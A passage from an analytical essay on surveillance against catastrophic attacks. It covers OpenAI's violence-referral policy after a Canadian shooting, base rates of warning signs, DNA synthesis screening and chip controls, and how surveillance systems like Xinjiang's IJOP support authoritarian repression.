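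Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI, and the minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, said after the meeting that he was disappointed the company had offered no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), described changes in a letter to Solomon. Mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases. The company has also made its referral criteria more flexible, because somebody planning violence may never mention the target, means or timing to a chatbot. O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of returning users, and wrote that under the new rules the company would refer the account it had banned in June to police.

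That last assurance is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI gave it when everyone knew what the user had gone on to do, and almost any rule can be made to cover one known case. It would mean more if the company had also said how many other users it would report to the police under the new rules. O'Leary wrote that work on the criteria had begun "several months ago", but did not mention applying them to cases the company had already closed. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that Solomon asked the company in March to review every message it had flagged in the past year. The result could have shown how many harmless people the looser rule would catch, but neither side appears to have published it.

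Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town for not having alerted the police, the German broadcaster DW reported. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, had called the new measures "cold comfort" and wanted federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police (The Logic, *OpenAI commits stronger safety protocols*). In September the province sued the company in California, arguing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to give the government the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Without that history, outsiders cannot judge whether the managers misread clear evidence of a plan or applied a strict rule to something vague.

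### Detecting and deciding

The software estimates how likely it is that a user is dangerous. Whether to call the police also depends on what the call might achieve and what it would cost if the user is harmless. Let $p$ be the chance that the user will attack, $q$ the chance that a referral would stop the attack, $M$ the harm an attack would do, and $F$ the harm of reporting a harmless person. A referral does more good than harm on average if

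$$p\,q\,M > (1-p)\,F.$$

If a mass shooting is 10,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, and a referral would stop one attack in ten, the company should refer anyone with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking. At that threshold, it would report about a thousand harmless people for each attacker. Requiring a credible and imminent risk sets a much higher threshold, which protects far more innocent users from needless police visits but will miss people like Van Rootselaar.

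Better software improves only the estimate of $p$. The value of $F$ is a matter of judgement, and armed officers at the door may be very bad for a frightened teenager with a violent imagination. The value of $q$ is also uncertain. About eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, and a call in June would have told the RCMP about disturbing messages but given no date or target. The police might have found grounds to act, or they might have visited once and closed the file. The province's claim that a call could have prevented the shooting is plausible, but nobody can now test it.

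When the possible harm is the end of civilization, $M$ is so large that even a tiny $p$ justifies a referral under the inequality, and nearly everyone who asks an odd question about viruses would be referred. As with staged testing, the remedy is to make the first consequence mild, such as a second reader or a delayed answer.

In March 2026, a Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had recorded which places she often visited, and he described waiting for her in a car park with a gun (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to local police, and they arrested him. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* adds that he had been harassing her with calls and texts. He pleaded guilty to charges that included aggravated stalking, and the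 court gave him eight years' probation. The referral clearly exposed a real offender, but it is less certain whether it prevented a murder, since his lawyer said he owned no guns. The plan was also unusually easy to recognise, because he had stated the target, the means and the timing.

Human review can also cancel a correct alarm. A woman suing OpenAI over a stalker alleges that the company's system deactivated his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human safety team restored it the next day, although one of his conversations was titled "Violence list expansion". Police later arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with assault and communicating bomb threats (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*). These are claims in a lawsuit, and the reviewers may have had reasons that the complaint leaves out.

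Lawsuits like these give companies a reason to report more people. A company that fails to report a killer may have to answer to a court, a minister and the bereaved families, while a harmless user may never learn why the police visited. Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI denies responsibility. It gave police information about the suspect's account after the attack, according to NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026).

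### The missing count

These systems would be much easier to judge if companies published how many users they refer to the police for planning violence, and what the police then find. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists no figure for violence referrals, though it does count other reports and requests. In the first half of 2026, the company sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation, or about 700 a day. It received 620 government requests for account data without the content of conversations, 146 requests for content, and 28 emergency requests.

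The difference probably reflects the law. American companies must report child sexual abuse material they find, and have a standard channel for doing so, but no general federal law requires them to report a user who seems likely to kill. Nobody outside the company can work out what share of its referrals were justified without knowing how many it made and what came of them. The number of attackers missed is even harder to find, because the company learns that it missed one only when the attacker is identified and somebody checks whether they had an account.

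### What attackers reveal beforehand

Many attackers tell somebody what they intend to do. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Gill, Horgan and Deckert studied 119 lone-actor terrorists and found that about 64 per cent had told family or friends of their intention. In 82 per cent of cases, other people knew about the grievance behind the plot. Researchers call such disclosure "leakage", and it is the best reason to think that monitoring could work even against people without accomplices.

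AI would detect only some of the signs of a planned attack. A remark over dinner leaves no text for software to read, and a chatbot company sees only what people type to its own chatbot. Bostrom's freedom tags would record the remark, but they would also record everyone else's dinners. Friends and relatives also have context that software lacks, such as whether the person always talks like that. This is consistent with New America's finding that community tips and informants started many terrorism investigations. But people who hear such a remark often do not believe it or do not know whom to tell, and helping them report it requires no surveillance.

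Attackers also leave signs other than words. Threat assessors use TRAP-18, a checklist of 18 warning signs for lone-actor terrorism. Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026), in *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, applied it to the man who murdered eleven worshippers in Pittsburgh in 2018 and found 13 of the 18 signs. Four suggested a high or imminent risk, including "last resort", a belief that violence has become the only option. But the researchers already knew what he had done, and a study of one attacker cannot show how many people with the same signs never hurt anybody. The attacker's clearest warning, a post saying that he was going in, appeared online only minutes before he started shooting.

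*Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* describes lone-actor attacks as the end of a "pathway toward violence". They are almost never impulsive, so there is usually time for someone to notice warning signs, but most of those signs are things that harmless people also do.

In *The Base Rate Study*, Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020) tried to measure how common possible warning signs of terrorism are. They surveyed 2,108 ordinary people from an online panel and compared the answers with records of 125 lone-actor terrorists. Some respondents answered sensitive questions directly. Others saw a list of statements that included a sensitive one and said only how many were true of them, which kept their individual answers private. The researchers then estimated how common the sensitive item was by comparing these totals with those for a list without it. This indirect method normally gives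 higher estimates of embarrassing behaviour than direct questions do, but here it gave lower ones, so the researchers preferred the direct answers.

No single factor predicted terrorism, but the terrorists were more likely than ordinary people to have attitudes that supported crime or violence and to have had contact with extremism. Ordinary people more often reported stressful events. That may be partly because survey respondents can mention private misfortunes that would never appear in records of a terrorist's life. Even so, the result is a reason not to build software that treats hardship as a sign of danger.

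Even the best warning sign would have to be extremely rare among innocent people to be useful. Suppose 64 per cent of plotters announce their intention. At Bostrom's base rate, an announcement would raise the chance that someone is a plotter to 1 per cent only if the software wrongly detected one from no more than about one innocent person in 16,000. Several weaker signs could together be as informative only if they were largely independent, but violent talk, extremist reading and a sense of grievance tend to occur in the same people.

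These studies describe people who used guns, knives and ordinary bombs, often to send a message to an audience. Someone who wanted to end civilization with a germ might have no reason to announce the plan, and most of what that person typed would look like ordinary biology work. Determined people also adapt once they know that someone is reading their messages.

### What police and intelligence agencies do with it

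In a 2020 study for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, concluded that systems which try to predict what an individual will do were likely to be of limited value for assessing threats. It was more optimistic about software that gathers information from many sources and flags items for an analyst to read. AI models have become much better since then, especially at translating, summarising and searching large collections of text. Those improvements help an analyst who already has a suspect, as the FBI did with Zazi, more than they help one who has to find an unknown person among millions.

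The agencies rarely disclose how well their own tools work, which models they run, where they set the thresholds or how many alarms turn out to be false. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a plotter could use a published threshold to judge how much it is safe to say. But a government could publish error rates, such as the share of flags that led to a charge and the share that turned up nothing, without revealing what triggered the flags.

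## Would watching dangerous materials work better than watching everyone?

Someone planning an attack may write nothing suspicious but still have to buy something. If the attack requires a material, machine or service that few suppliers provide, governments can monitor those suppliers and leave nearly everyone else alone. Security specialists call such a requirement a choke point. Monitoring choke points is the most promising use of narrow AI for preventing catastrophe, because the software only has to recognise a listed item in an order, rather than infer a stranger's intentions from video. But it protects only against attacks that need the item, and cheaper equipment is making some choke points easier to avoid.

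### How DNA synthesis screening works

DNA synthesis is the best-developed example in biology. A biologist sends a company a genetic sequence as a string of letters, and the company builds the molecule and posts it back. Most orders go into ordinary research, vaccines and gene therapies. But a virus is little more than a short stretch of genetic code in a protein shell, and in 2002 microbiologists built the poliovirus genome from scratch. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the cost at 300,000 dollars then and under 1,000 dollars now. Staff at Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds DNA security, wrote the guide, so they are advocates as well as experts.

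When an order arrives, software compares it with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The company also checks who the customer is, usually from publications, employers and sanctions lists, and whether the stated purpose makes sense. If the software finds a match, a specialist reviews it alongside the customer's details. The specialist may decide the match is harmless, ask for an explanation, refuse the order or report it to the police.

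Cameras cannot show which DNA sequence is in a tube. Monitoring DNA orders avoids this problem because each order contains the sequence, along with a name and an address.

Sentinel Bio and its research partners compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Almost every route to an engineered pandemic germ requires synthetic DNA, whereas restricting an item needed for only one germ would push an attacker towards another. Gene-length DNA is also hard to make at home, so there are only about 200 suppliers. By contrast, restricting the broth used to grow bacteria would achieve nothing, because hobbyists already make their own.

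The software can raise a false alarm by mistaking a harmless sequence for a dangerous one, or by correctly identifying part of a dangerous virus that a vaccine researcher has good reason to order. Better matching reduces the mistakes, but only the customer check can clear the researcher. IFP says that tools such as SecureDNA produce few false positives, but gives no rate. A rate measured at one company might not apply at another, because companies use different databases and no government has specified in enough detail which sequences they should flag. An industry consortium has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk to fill that gap.

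In a study that IFP cites, AI-assisted customer checks cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 with a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate. It is less clear how well either method would detect a careful impostor.

### What a smaller group changes

Suppose that one million people worldwide use the equipment or services that an attack requires. A check with a 0.1 per cent false positive rate would flag about 1,000 innocent people among them, compared with 8.3 million if the authorities ran it on everyone. Checking any group of a million would reduce false alarms by that much. Whether a flagged person is more likely to be a plotter depends on how many plotters the group contains. The table uses Bostrom's figure of 8,300 plotters and the 99 per cent sensitivity from the earlier calculations.

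| Plotters among the 1 million users | Innocents flagged per plotter flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a plotter | Plotters missed, out of 8,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 (every attack needs the equipment) | 0.12 | 89% | 83 |
| 83 (one attack in a hundred needs it) | 12 | 8% | 8,218 |
| 1 (users are no riskier than anyone else) | 1,000 | 0.1% | 8,299 |

If every plotter needs the equipment, a flagged user is probably a plotter, even though equally accurate software was nearly useless on the whole population. If only 83 plotters need it, flags are still far more informative than in a search of everyone, but the check misses the 99 per cent of plotters who don't use the equipment. If plotters are no more common among users than elsewhere, a flag is no more informative than in a search of everyone.

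If a share $r$ of plotters must pass through the choke point and the check has sensitivity $s$, the system catches a share $rs$ of all plotters. Even in the best row of the table, 83 plotters get through. Where a single success could end civilization, the earlier calculation allowed only one miss in 79,000, so $r$ and $s$ would both have to be almost exactly 1.

Working with a small group does make it easier to reduce misses. The authorities could lower the threshold until the check flagged a tenth of all users and still have only 100,000 people to investigate. They could even spend an hour on every user, which would take 500 full-time staff, compared with more than four million for the whole world. The consequences of a flag could also be limited to a delayed parcel and a phone call.

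### How many suppliers screen

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. IFP's smaller count of 200 suppliers covers only companies that make gene-length DNA. More than 69 suppliers probably screen, because a company can screen without advertising it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened their orders, while smaller ones were inconsistent. The share of orders screened is therefore presumably higher than the share of companies that screen, but an attacker can choose a company that doesn't. IFP reports that several tests by outside teams have found current screening inadequate against a determined buyer.

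IFP's target for 2030 is for more than 80 per cent of companies to screen and for 90 per cent to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the 90 per cent applies to the companies that screen, an attacker who picked a company at random would still succeed at the first attempt 28 per cent of the time ($1-0.8\times0.9=0.28$), far more often than one time in 79,000.

IFP argues that partial coverage does more than this suggests, because an attacker who can't tell which companies screen may decide not to try, and one who tries may lead the police to the plot. Its example is LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one. I expect the effect on catastrophic attackers to be smaller, because a professional who steals 100 cars has an 87 per cent chance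 of taking at least one with a transmitter, whereas a plotter may need to succeed only once. Uncertainty could well put off people who are half-hearted or afraid of prison. Members of the apocalyptic residual do not fear prison, but they want to succeed, so the prospect of failure might push some of them towards another method.

IFP and the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande also modelled how the risk falls as more companies take part. In the model, screening reduced the risk very little until coverage passed 50 or 60 per cent, after which the risk fell quickly. If the model is right, persuading a few more companies to volunteer would achieve almost nothing, and only a legal requirement is likely to bring in enough of them.

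### The rules in late 2026

Companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily in the 2000s, and the US government issued its first guidance, also voluntary, in 2010 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). On 5 November 2026, the White House made screening a condition of federal research money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, describes the rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Laboratories with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged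 orders and keep records for at least eight years. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The main improvement is that NIST will now test both the screening software and the suppliers. Under the 2024 framework that the policy replaces, suppliers only had to declare that they screened. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but was unsure whether NIST would get the funds to do this testing.

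The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier. Researchers, technologists and former White House officials made a similar demand in June in an open letter published by GEN, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

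Under the new policy, the health department will keep a public list of certified suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Laboratories need the list to know where they may buy, but it conflicts with IFP's strategy. IFP had warned against publishing such a list because it reduces an attacker's uncertainty. A law that covered every supplier would largely remove the conflict.

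The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would go further than the American policy by requiring every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union to screen, whoever the customer is, and to report suspicious transactions. Mehta and Hopkins say fines could reach 5 per cent of a company's annual global revenue, and that adoption is expected in 2027. Ministers were still arguing about the act in June, but the dispute was over how long drug companies should keep their monopolies, according to Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026).

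Britain published screening guidance in October 2024 that covers customers, sequences and desktop machines, but compliance is voluntary. The government has since named mandatory screening as a priority. IFP cites an estimate that mandatory screening would bring Britain £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, though any such figure depends on a guess about how likely an engineered pandemic is.

A third of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in China, which has no national screening rules, though some large Chinese suppliers, including BGI, have joined the industry's voluntary scheme. American rules can also influence foreign companies that want American customers. IFP knows of a German supplier that bought better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of purchases, and that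 rules for the whole US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. That is a lot for one country to achieve alone, but the risk from the other orders would remain in countries without rules.

### Uranium, laboratory staff and computer chips

Governments have controlled plutonium and highly enriched uranium for much longer. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare states' records with what is in storage, seal containers and install cameras in storerooms. Bostrom notes that only nine states have nuclear weapons, and that no private group is thought ever to have had one. This is partly because producing the material takes an industrial plant. A government set on building a bomb can still expel the inspectors, as North Korea did. But controlling one scarce ingredient means that nobody has to track every buyer of the metalwork, electronics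 and explosives that a bomb also needs.

Biological material is harder to keep track of because it grows. Weighing can reveal that a kilogram of plutonium is missing, but it would not reveal the loss of a few cells, which can multiply into billions.

Biological security therefore depends more on the people who have access. Bostrom suggests background checks and monitoring for staff in some types of laboratory, and licences for amateur biologists. The United States already requires FBI checks on people who work with the most dangerous listed germs and toxins. If 10,000 people work in such laboratories and are no more likely than anyone else to be plotters, there is about a 1 per cent chance that any of them is a plotter. A check with a 0.1 per cent false positive rate would flag ten innocent people. The check may still be worthwhile, because each worker could do unusual harm and ten cases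 are few enough to investigate properly.

Vetting can also fail. The US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist with a security clearance at the army's biodefence laboratory, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, so no court tested the evidence.

Proposals to track AI chips apply the same idea to computing. Training the most capable AI models takes many thousands of specialised chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of confirming their location. Other proposals would have chips keep records so that inspectors could tell whether the owner had done an unusually large training run. Inspectors would find forbidden AI research more easily than Turchin's AI police would, because a building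 full of chips is difficult to hide. However, a chip's location does not reveal what a model is for. A finished model is also easy to copy and can run on far fewer chips than it took to train, so controls on chips would have to work before training ended.

### When the ingredients are everywhere

A choke point is useful only if it is hard for attackers to avoid and few other people need it. All 8,300 plotters in "easy nukes" would need glass, metal and a battery, but everyone else needs them too, so the monitored group would again be the whole world. In the 83-plotter case, few people use the equipment, but most attackers can do without it.

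Known hazards vary a good deal in this respect.

| Hazard | Possible choke point | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | States that make their own |
| Engineered germ | Synthetic DNA, live samples, laboratory services | Desktop machines and cheaper methods |
| Chemical weapon | Certain precursor chemicals | Ordinary industrial uses |
| Dangerous AI model | Specialised chips | Copying, and more efficient training |
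| Cyberattack | Access to the most capable AI models, at most | Models that anyone can download |
| "Easy nukes" | None | |

Customer checks matter most where an ingredient has ordinary uses. Aum Shinrikyo bought chemicals for its sarin through companies it controlled, which made the purchases look like normal business.

The table covers only hazards that people already understand. Nobody can choose a choke point for a weapon that nobody has imagined, and Sentinel Bio's survey of more than 200 intervention points covered only biological threats. As far as is publicly known, every weapon that could kill millions of people today needs at least one scarce input. That is mildly reassuring, but it is weaker evidence about future inventions than it seems, because civilization might not have survived the discovery of a weapon that needed nothing scarce.

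### Are the choke points disappearing?

In 2019 Bostrom suggested that a small number of closely monitored companies should provide DNA synthesis as a service, rather than letting anyone buy a machine. The market has moved the other way, with benchtop synthesisers that print DNA in the customer's own laboratory. IFP says few are in use so far, but they are on course to make longer sequences and become more common.

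With mail order, a separate company checks the customer's sequence, but a benchtop machine leaves the check with the customer, so its security depends on the machine's locks. The new American policy requires these machines to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* argues that cryptography can allow screening even on machines that never connect to a network. It also recommends checks on the chemical reagents the machines use, which could be another choke point if few companies sell them.

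These measures are much easier to build into new machines than to add to old ones. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in 王's report that the American policy covers only new machines and merely encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace those already in laboratories. If 5 per cent of plotters could get access to an unmonitored machine, the system could catch at most 95 per cent of them, however good the screening was elsewhere.

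Sentinel Bio has become more cautious about synthesis screening. Five months after the IFP guide, Monrad and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, because of technical advances, screening gene-length orders was no longer enough on its own. They remain optimistic and are funding better algorithms and the screening of shorter sequences. But they accept that synthesis screening might become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would give it lower priority. As far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) also warns, in *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability*, that oversight lacks the enforcement capacity to keep up as technical barriers fall.

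Sentinel Bio's response is a new programme to add more choke points, starting with live pathogens, contract research companies, automated laboratories and plasmids, small loops of DNA that biologists use to carry genes. Several imperfect checks can be much better than one if an attacker must pass all of them. But if each check guards a different route, the attacker only needs to get past the weakest. Someone who obtained a live pathogen, for instance, would not need to build its genome, so IFP considers live samples about as important to secure as synthetic DNA.

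IFP presents screening as a way to give researchers time to develop vaccines and other defences. This aim is more modest than Bostrom's permanent stabilization, and more realistic because new equipment may let people bypass screening.

### How much of private life it touches

Most people never order synthetic DNA, so screening does not affect them. When someone does order it, the supplier sees the sequence, the customer's name and address, and some evidence of their employment and past work, but does not see inside their home or hear their conversations.

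The difference in cost is just as large. At $1.18 each, checking a million customers would cost about $1.2 million. Bostrom's Panopticon would cost about $1.2 trillion a year, roughly a million times as much. Sequence software, inspections and police work would add to the cost of checking customers, but the total would still be far below the Panopticon's.

Watching materials still burdens scientists. Eight years of order records can reveal what a laboratory is working on, including a company's unannounced products. Checks that rely on publications and well-known employers will probably also delay honest orders more often when they come from students, small firms and scientists in poorer countries, who have less of a record to show.

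The proposed improvements would collect more data. IFP favours a shared credential, so that researchers would prove their legitimacy once instead of at every supplier, and a clearing house where companies could compare orders. Monrad and colleagues want to combine warning signs from across the biological supply chain and develop ways to pass them to the police. Both proposals would make it harder for an attacker to spread suspicious activity among several companies, but they would also create a fuller record of what each biologist does. IFP's credential would also work on AI platforms. The monitored group would stay small if the credential applied only to specialised biology tools. But hundreds of millions of people use general chatbots for everything from homework to medical worries, so extending the credential to those chatbots would give a system designed to watch a few laboratories access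 to a great deal of private information.

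## How do narrow surveillance tools strengthen authoritarian rule?

A government that records purchases, messages and movements to find attackers can use the same records to find its opponents, which is much easier. For a 90 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe, a system could miss at most about one plotter in 79,000. A ruler can miss most opponents and stay in power, as long as too few of them act together, and may not mind detaining innocent people. Tools that are far too inaccurate to protect civilization may therefore work well for repression, and they do not need general AI. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that existing AI surveillance gives states more knowledge of their citizens and more power over them.

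### What the tools do for a ruler

Surveillance tools reduce the number of people it takes to watch a population. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed 91,000 full-time officers, or one for roughly every 170 people. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) puts China's domestic security agency at about 100,000 agents, or one for every 14,000 people. At the Stasi's ratio, it would need 8.4 million. Technology explains only part of the difference, because China also relies on millions of informants, but it lets the police do some tasks with far less labor. To track someone traveling between cities, the Stasi would have had to send somebody to follow them. When someone travels from Beijing to Shanghai today, the Shanghai police know where they are as soon as they turn on their phone, the political scientist Minxin Pei told Cheung (2024) in *Minxin Pei on China’s Surveillance State*.

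The police can also find opponents before they organise. People planning a protest have to agree on a time and place, and any message between them could reveal the plan to the police. Suppose a protest needs 20 organisers, software has an independent 10 per cent chance of detecting each one, and finding one leads the police to the rest. The chance that all 20 go undetected is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 per cent, so the police would discover the plan about 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a lone attacker.

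Once the police know who the organisers are, they can arrest a few people instead of confronting a crowd. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) predicts that better surveillance will lead dictators to arrest more people and spend less on welfare. In Xu's account, people who fear punishment hide their views, so a dictator has trouble telling radical opponents from moderate ones. One response is to fund welfare and public services for everybody, which gives moderates less reason to join the radicals. A dictator who can identify the radicals can jail them instead, which costs less.

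Arresting individuals also puts less strain on the regime's supporters. USIP's *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (2021) warns that surveillance technology leaves protesters fewer opportunities to provoke defections among regime loyalists. A soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd, but quietly arresting one organiser at home is much less likely to test anyone's loyalty.

Finally, surveillance leads people to censor themselves. Chen and Zhan's *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* argues from Chinese evidence that pervasive monitoring makes people regulate their own behaviour and watch one another, but that the effect fades as they get used to being monitored and reconsider the risk of disobeying. Vague rules probably make people more cautious. In Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression*, a former resident of Xinjiang, in north-west China, describes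 police plugging his phone into a device without explaining what they were looking for. He said people were frightened because they did not know which apps or websites counted as unlawful.

Xu points out that frightened people hide their opinions, which makes a ruler's real opponents harder to identify. A government that wants good information therefore has reason to keep its surveillance inconspicuous.

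### How Xinjiang's system works

The Chinese authorities have taken these methods furthest in Xinjiang, home to 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. A campaign of mass detention began there in late 2016, and Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates that the government held up to a million people in "political education" camps. One of the main surveillance systems is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that officials use with it and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineer it. The researchers learned what data officials enter and what tasks they receive. They could not log in to the central system, so they did not learn exactly how it analyses the data.

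The platform collects data from street cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones and computers. It also tracks the use of vehicles, identity cards, electricity and petrol stations, and appears to use records of parcel deliveries. Officials gather the rest in person, using an app that prompts them to enter details such as a person's height, blood type, car colour and political affiliation. In some situations, it also prompts them to record whether the person belongs to any of 36 suspect "person types".

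The system then flags behavior its designers consider abnormal, such as using a phone registered to somebody else, consuming too much electricity or leaving one's home area without permission. Much of this seems to work by simple rules. For example, the system orders an investigation if the driver of a car is not its registered owner. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes the same combination of advanced computer vision for collecting information and simple rules for deciding whom to detain.

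When the system flags someone, it sends an official an "investigative mission" with the person's name, address, identity number and phone number. The official visits the person or their relatives and asks set questions about bank accounts, family members and any use of 51 suspect internet tools, including WhatsApp and many services for getting around censorship. The official then records whether the person seems suspicious. Police and other officials decide who goes to a camp, apparently without involving any prosecutor or court.

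The app also helps superiors control the officials. It logs their location when they submit information and scores their performance, which makes it harder for them to neglect the work or protect their neighbours.

But the system has not reduced the need for labour in Xinjiang. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor people at home, about one for every 65 Turkic Muslims, and the IJOP's flags created more work. One official told Human Rights Watch that staff could not complete all the checks properly. They asked leading questions, such as whether a villager had just been working in the fields, and recorded that everything was fine.

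### Whom the system selected

Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a leaked list of over 2,000 Uyghurs from Aksu prefecture whom the authorities detained between 2016 and 2018, apparently after the IJOP had flagged them. Relatives abroad recognised 18 names, and two experts on the region judged the list authentic. Most entries explain the detention in a sentence or two at most. The reasons include studying the Quran without permission, travelling to Turkey, repeatedly switching off a phone, and being born after 1980. A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T was listed for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from her sister's foreign number.

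Human Rights Watch concludes that the "vast majority" of the people on the list were in detention for lawful, non-violent behaviour, though it gives no exact count. The authorities cited terrorism or extremism for about 10 per cent, but accused none of them of committing, inciting, supporting or plotting violence. About four in five of that group were on the list because of a connection to someone else. The remaining 40 or so, 2 per cent of the list, had supposedly downloaded or shared extremist material themselves.

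The list includes only people who were detained, so it does not show how many others the system flagged and officials cleared. Quotas explain the detentions better than poor software does. The official who described the faked checks said that staff at first detained people who had spread terrorist videos, funded a banned group or joined riots, but that once they were given quotas, they detained drunks, lazy people and quarrelling neighbours and accused them of extremism. A more accurate system would not have helped while officials still had a quota to fill.

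The Chinese government said in 2019 that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. If it held a million people in camps, it held about 77 for each terrorist it claimed to have caught. That ratio is below the hundred innocent prisoners per plotter that Bostrom thought a frightened public would accept. This limit offers no protection if the government decides who counts as a terrorist, and Chinese law defines terrorism and extremism broadly enough to cover wearing a beard or veil.

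Officials have also used IJOP data to vet applicants for police jobs and to choose politically reliable people for factory work elsewhere in China. The company that built IJOP has built another platform, under a contract worth nearly $43 million, in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, the region with China's highest concentration of Hui Muslims. It is unclear how officials there use the system.

### Arrests and public spending

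Xinjiang shows how surveillance and repression work together, but it is hard to know what the authorities would have done there without the software. Xu tried to isolate the effect of surveillance by studying the Golden Shield Project, a police network that China introduced in different places at different times. Its first phase, completed in 2005, linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports. If a blacklisted petitioner (someone who takes complaints to higher authorities) booked a train to Beijing, the system matched the ticket to a list of names, which does not require AI, and alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

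Xu compared changes in spending over time between counties that had finished installing the system and counties that had not. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any fixed difference between the two groups. About 40 prefectures had finished by 2005, and about 280 had not. In the main calculation, public security spending then rose by 11.6 per cent more in the counties with the system. The figure is 3.6 per cent in a calculation that accounts for the previous year's spending. Xu treats these as upper and lower bounds. A third method, which gives more weight to comparison counties with similar earlier trends, puts the increase at 6.9 per cent. The figures exclude most of the cost of the system, which the central government paid.

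The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts, in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu counted political detentions in a database kept by a US congressional commission, which had 4,531 usable entries for 2006 to 2017. Pilot counties averaged about 0.095 more recorded political detentions a year than other counties, against a mean of 0.13, which Xu describes as nearly double. The effect remained when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang. The total is small, about 63 extra detentions a year across all 660 places, but the database probably misses many cases.

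By 2017 the difference had disappeared. The police may have already arrested most of the active dissidents, or dissidents may have learned to hide. Xu's data are not enough to determine which explanation is right. If the first is, a fall in arrests may mean that repression has succeeded.

Compared with other counties, those with the first-phase system also increased their security spending by about 29 million yuan more and their welfare spending by about 31 million yuan less. This fits Xu's theory, but the evidence is weaker than that on arrests. Xu identified the 40 prefectures from a list of those the Ministry of Public Security had honoured for excellent work on the project, so their police may have been unusually ambitious anyway. The camera pilots, by contrast, were spread fairly evenly across the provinces, and earlier political arrests did not predict which counties the ministry chose.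 The spending data also cover only two years after the system was complete.

### Facial recognition and unrest

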